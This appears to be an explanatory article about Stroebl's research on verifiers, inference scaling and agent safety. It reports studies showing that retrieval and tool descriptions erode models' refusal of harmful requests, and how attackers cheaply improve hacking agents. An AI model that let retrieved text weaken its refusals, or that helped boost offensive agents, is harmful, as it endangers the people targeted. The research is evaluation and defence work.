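Unit tests only pass or fail a program, but some verifiers score each answer. A user can then raise the score required to accept an answer, or generate several answers and take the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-N. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *ROC-N-Reroll* that the verifier's errors still affect both methods. They proved that accuracy on a given problem depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the required score changes.

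Resampling until an answer reached the required score beat best-of-N with the same amount of computation, but the two methods reached the same accuracy with unlimited computation. Dorner and colleagues also found that results with a lot of computation generally can't be predicted from results with little, so early gains may level off unexpectedly.

The result depends on how reliable the highest scores are, which varies by subject. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and scoring models. On one set of mathematics problems, taking the answer with the highest score was 86% to 93% accurate, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting answers with language model judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was about 43% accurate, worse than asking a single judge once.

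Comparing answers with each other can work better than judging them one at a time. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, attempt each SWE-bench Verified task eight times. Model-based critics removed repairs that looked faulty. A model then compared the remaining repairs in pairs, and the one that won the most comparisons became the answer. The system had no access to the benchmark's hidden tests.

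A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, and this method solved 76.4%. At least one of the eight repairs was correct on 79.0% of tasks, so the method captured over three-quarters of the possible gain. With sixteen attempts, that share would have risen only to 79.2%. On most of the tasks the method failed, none of the eight repairs was correct, so better selection would not have helped.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the same reported score, 76.4%, so here a weak model matched a much stronger one by trying again. But a version of the method that scored 76.2% cost about $1.10 per task, compared with a reported $1.05 for Claude Opus 4.5, although the two figures come from different set-ups. Repairs counted as correct if they passed the benchmark's own tests, and *SWE-ABS* suggests that those tests accept many wrong repairs. Stroebl and his co-authors had warned that imperfect tests can hide differences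 between models in this way.

Selection also worked less well with repairs from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, capturing only 24% of the possible gain. That rose to 40% when the judge could read the rest of the software project. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that a judge with misleading preferences could even make results worse than a single attempt.

In their theory, a judge that is right slightly more than half the time becomes reliable if it votes often enough, but this assumes that its mistakes are independent, and often they aren't. On Iyengar's mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Asking nine times instead of once made almost no difference on those problems, though it added as much as 4.8 percentage points on GPQA.

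### Was AI progress slowing down?

Stroebl also joined a wider debate about inference scaling. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), an essay by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, appeared on December 18, after news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into trouble with their next models. The newsletter's index page, *AI hype*, lists only Narayanan and Kapoor, who run the newsletter, but the essay's byline includes Stroebl. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) also credited Stroebl in a post the next day, calling the essay "the single most insightful essay about AI and LLMs" he had seen in a long time.

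The essay argued that it was too early to declare the end of progress from larger models. It predicted that inference scaling would bring rapid but uneven gains in the short term. Coding and mathematics would benefit because their answers are easier to check, while writing and translation would benefit little.

It also cited the resampling paper, saying that in many realistic coding settings performance peaks and then falls after about ten attempts. It left out the condition that performance falls only if a wrong answer counts as worse than no answer. Plain accuracy levels off instead of falling.

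The forecast of rapid gains held up well. OpenAI announced o3 that same month. According to TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, o3 scored higher than o1 on hard science questions, where o1 had already beaten human experts.

The essay was also right that reasoning models' poor performance as agents would be fairly easy to fix. At the time, the best agent on CORE-Bench scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 24% with o1-mini, a reasoning model. Narayanan and his co-authors blamed scaffolds built for ordinary models and a lack of training with tools. Within a year, Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly solved the benchmark's hardest tasks, using a scaffold made by the model's developer.

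The essay expressed more doubt about very large amounts of computation, saying it "remains to be seen" whether generating millions of tokens would help with any real-world problem. It now helps on at least some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues found that large token budgets helped with mathematics but barely with software repair, so the essay's prediction of uneven benefits has held up better than its doubt about scale.

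It is harder to say how much of the progress since then came from inference scaling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now use more computation partly because they complete larger tasks. It concludes that most recent progress probably did not come from an unsustainable rise in computation per task.

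## What did he find about agent safety, cyber risk and language models' range?

Stroebl also co-wrote five 2025 papers on subjects other than cost and resampling. He is not the first author of any, but he is listed as an equal contributor with the first author on two. Two of the five papers are about safety, and both concern differences between how evaluators test a model and how people use it. One examines whether a model still refuses harmful requests when it becomes part of an agent, and the other examines how much an attacker could improve an agent after its release.

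### Does access to documents make a model less safe?

Many agents look things up before they answer, a step called retrieval. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested whether retrieval makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests and more likely to repeat stereotypes. Stroebl was the second of four authors. The paper was first called *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, and ML Anthology lists it under its conference title, *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents*.

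The team used GPT-4o-mini and four small open models with three to seven billion parameters. Each model answered the same prompts alone, as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and as one that could search the web. For the open models, the team also tested "uncensored" copies, which lack the internal feature that produces refusals. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with human grades on samples of 50.

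Retrieval made the models more accurate. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the average score of Meta's Llama 3.2 rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5. But every model also refused fewer harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates for one of the two web agents the team built, tested on SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks such as spreading misinformation.

| Model | Alone | With Wikipedia | With web search | Uncensored copy, alone |
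|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | not tested |

According to the abstract, ordinary models with retrieval often behave less safely than uncensored models without it. In the main results, this holds mostly for questions about stereotypes. On one of the two stereotype tests, three of the four open models refused less often with retrieval than their uncensored copies did. On both sets of harmful requests, the uncensored copies always refused least.

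The results on stereotypes are also harder to interpret. The original test questions included short invented stories that no search could find, so the team cut them down to questions such as "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?" An agent that looks up the answer and reports it can score badly for bias. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about domestic violence emphasised that most victims are women. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that statistics support this, but said it could reinforce stereotypes.

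Adding safety instructions to the agents' prompts helped more than the paper's summary suggests. With the second web agent, the instructions raised the average refusal rate on SafeArena from 60% to 75%, compared with 84% for the models alone. Llama 3.2's rate returned to its original 82%. Yu and colleagues nevertheless list the failure of such instructions among their main findings.

Access to Wikipedia reduced refusals less in larger models. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, refused 82% of SafeArena tasks without Wikipedia and 24% with it. For the largest version, with 27 billion, the figures were 91% and 70%. The gap was almost two-thirds smaller in the largest version, though the team pointed out that it did not disappear.

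### What causes the loss of safety?

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues varied what a Llama 3.2 agent retrieved from Wikipedia. A single document produced most of the drop in safety, and retrieving more documents over several rounds of searching added little to it. Tripling the accuracy of the search did not reduce safety further and often improved it slightly. They concluded that the mere presence of retrieved text changes how a model behaves.

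However, an agent also differs from a plain model in its prompt, which describes tools and tells it to search and answer. Yu and colleagues suggested that this could distract the model from judging whether a request is acceptable, but their experiments could not separate the prompt's effect from that of the documents.

Two later studies separated them, with different results. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models a fixed web page with each harmful request and rated the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 with no page, 2.47 with the page's text pasted into the prompt, and 2.66 when the model fetched the page itself. Most of the increase came from the text, and using a tool added some more.

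The retrieved text had to be relevant, though. When the models fetched pages on unrelated subjects, the average was 1.72, slightly lower than with no page at all.

More surprisingly, relevant pages that warned against the harmful act also raised the average, to 2.25. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote one after reading a page about evacuating a building, though the page contained no threats to copy. The harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page, so Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page activates what the model already knows about the subject.

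Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, attribute agents' weaker refusal of harmful requests to the format of their tool descriptions. Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. The researchers then measured how clearly the model's internal activity, just before it began to answer, distinguished harmful from harmless requests. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.93 for the chatbot and 0.74 for the agent. Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text, instead of the usual structured code, raised the agent's score to 0.89. Replacing the words in the descriptions with nonsense but keeping the structure raised it only to 0.78.

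They took these measurements before the model had retrieved anything, so documents can't explain this loss. In Nawal and colleagues' study, pasted text had an effect even though the model had no tools, so tool descriptions can't have caused it. Documents and tool descriptions probably both cause losses, and the agents that Stroebl and his co-authors tested were exposed to both.

Pan and colleagues also found that screening requests worked better than safety instructions. Their system first checks each request using plain-text tool descriptions, and passes it to the agent only if it seems safe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 24% to 71%.

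The problem may extend to an agent's own notes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines agents that save notes on past tasks and consult them later. Even harmless notes could lead an agent to do something unsafe, because the notes focus on how to get things done.

The effect seems to be much smaller in many stronger models. When Nawal and colleagues repeated the test of pages with warnings on six leading commercial models, harmfulness rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. But it rose by 0.61 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than the average for the small open models. The finding that agents refuse less than chatbots has held up well, but the large drops that Yu and colleagues measured are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

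### How much can an attacker improve an agent?

Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it could help with cyberattacks. These tests usually measure an agent as it is, but an attacker who obtains the model can keep improving the agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimated how much an attacker with little money and no help from experts or stronger models could improve it. Stroebl was the second of six authors, and the paper credits him and Boyi Wei with equal contributions.

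The team compared five general ways of improving an agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model from Alibaba. They tested the agent on hacking exercises in which it must find a hidden piece of text. The original agent solved 58% of the exercises on a single attempt. The best method used less than $40 of computing time and raised that rate by over 40% in relative terms, to more than 80%.

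The argument draws on Stroebl's work on resampling. The limit on what repeated attempts can achieve matters little here, because a hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked. Cybersecurity is therefore one of the fields where extra computation should help most, and criminals may earn enough from an attack to pay for the computation.

The 40% figure applies only when an attacker can start again after a failure, and it compares one attempt by the original agent with several by the improved one. Many real systems lock an account or block an address after a few failed attempts, and the team found that a small budget helped less in such cases. The exercises were also fairly easy, and the main test had only 36, all from a high school competition.

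Wei and colleagues wanted evaluators to take these improvements into account. None of the seven earlier evaluations they reviewed, which included safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, covered more than two of the five methods. They asked evaluators, at a minimum, to keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until an agent stopped improving, and to show that it had stopped.

They also saw a legal reason to do so. American courts may hold a developer responsible for foreseeable changes to its model. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered modified versions of a model if the modification used less than a set amount of computation.

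### Later evidence on cyber risk

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that low token budgets can also hide agents' cyber abilities. In one simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget under 30 million tokens, according to AISI. The technology news site The Decoder reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens.

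AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and the other with seven. The models performed better the more computation they used, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off. This supports Wei and colleagues' warning but makes their advice to test agents until they stop improving harder to follow, because evaluators may never reach that point.

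These studies gave agents larger budgets but did not test everything an attacker might change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have reportedly used better scaffolds to get more cyber capability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

Evaluators have been slow to adopt the broader approach. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a Meta coding model, rates the model's cyber risk as "moderate". The assessors gave the agent only basic tools and said this might understate its abilities. They left tests of maliciously retrained versions to future reports.

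Newer models have made the 2025 scores obsolete. AISI reports that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of its narrow cyber tasks, which would take a person up to 12 hours. An attacker could do little to improve performance on tasks of that kind, so the difference between a fixed test and a determined attacker now matters mainly for longer operations.

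### More varied answers

Repeated attempts help only if a model's answers differ, and the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant tends to make those answers more alike. In *Hindsight Merging* (2025), Veselovsky, Stroebl and colleagues tried to restore the variety. Stroebl was the second of seven authors, after Veselovsky, who later co-founded Rid with him.

Their method takes a weighted average of the parameters of the finished model and a version saved earlier in its training. The merged models still followed instructions well. On a coding benchmark, their pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct) was 20% to 50% higher than that of the ordinary assistants. As with any resampling, though, someone must still pick out the correct answer from among the attempts.

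A second paper with Veselovsky, *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025), measured how often language models give a culturally local answer only when the prompt specifies the place. For example, GPT-4o answered "orange", as an American would, when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Stroebl was third of eight authors and one of three equally contributing first authors.

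The team asked seven models questions with two possible answers, one American and one from another country. The questions were either in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali with no context, or in English with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The models usually chose the local answer more often in English with that sentence than in the local language without it. The gap was over 10 percentage points for most models and reached 68 points for one model in Bengali. A benchmark that names the country therefore measures what a model knows, but not what a Turkish speaker will get by asking in Turkish without that context.

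When prompts named the country, the stories that models wrote became more alike and more stereotyped. The team tried changing the model's internal activity instead. They recorded the average difference in that activity between prompts with and without the country, then added this difference while the model was answering. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, this raised the share of local answers for Turkey from 56% to 70%, compared with 91% when the prompt named the country. The stories were also more varied and less stereotyped than those from prompts that named the country, although software judged them rather than people from the cultures concerned.

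Stroebl was also second of five authors on a sociology paper, *The Book of Life approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). They turned Dutch government records on 4 million people into over 100 million short written life histories that language models can analyse. They described the work as a proof of concept and left testing its predictions to a companion paper.
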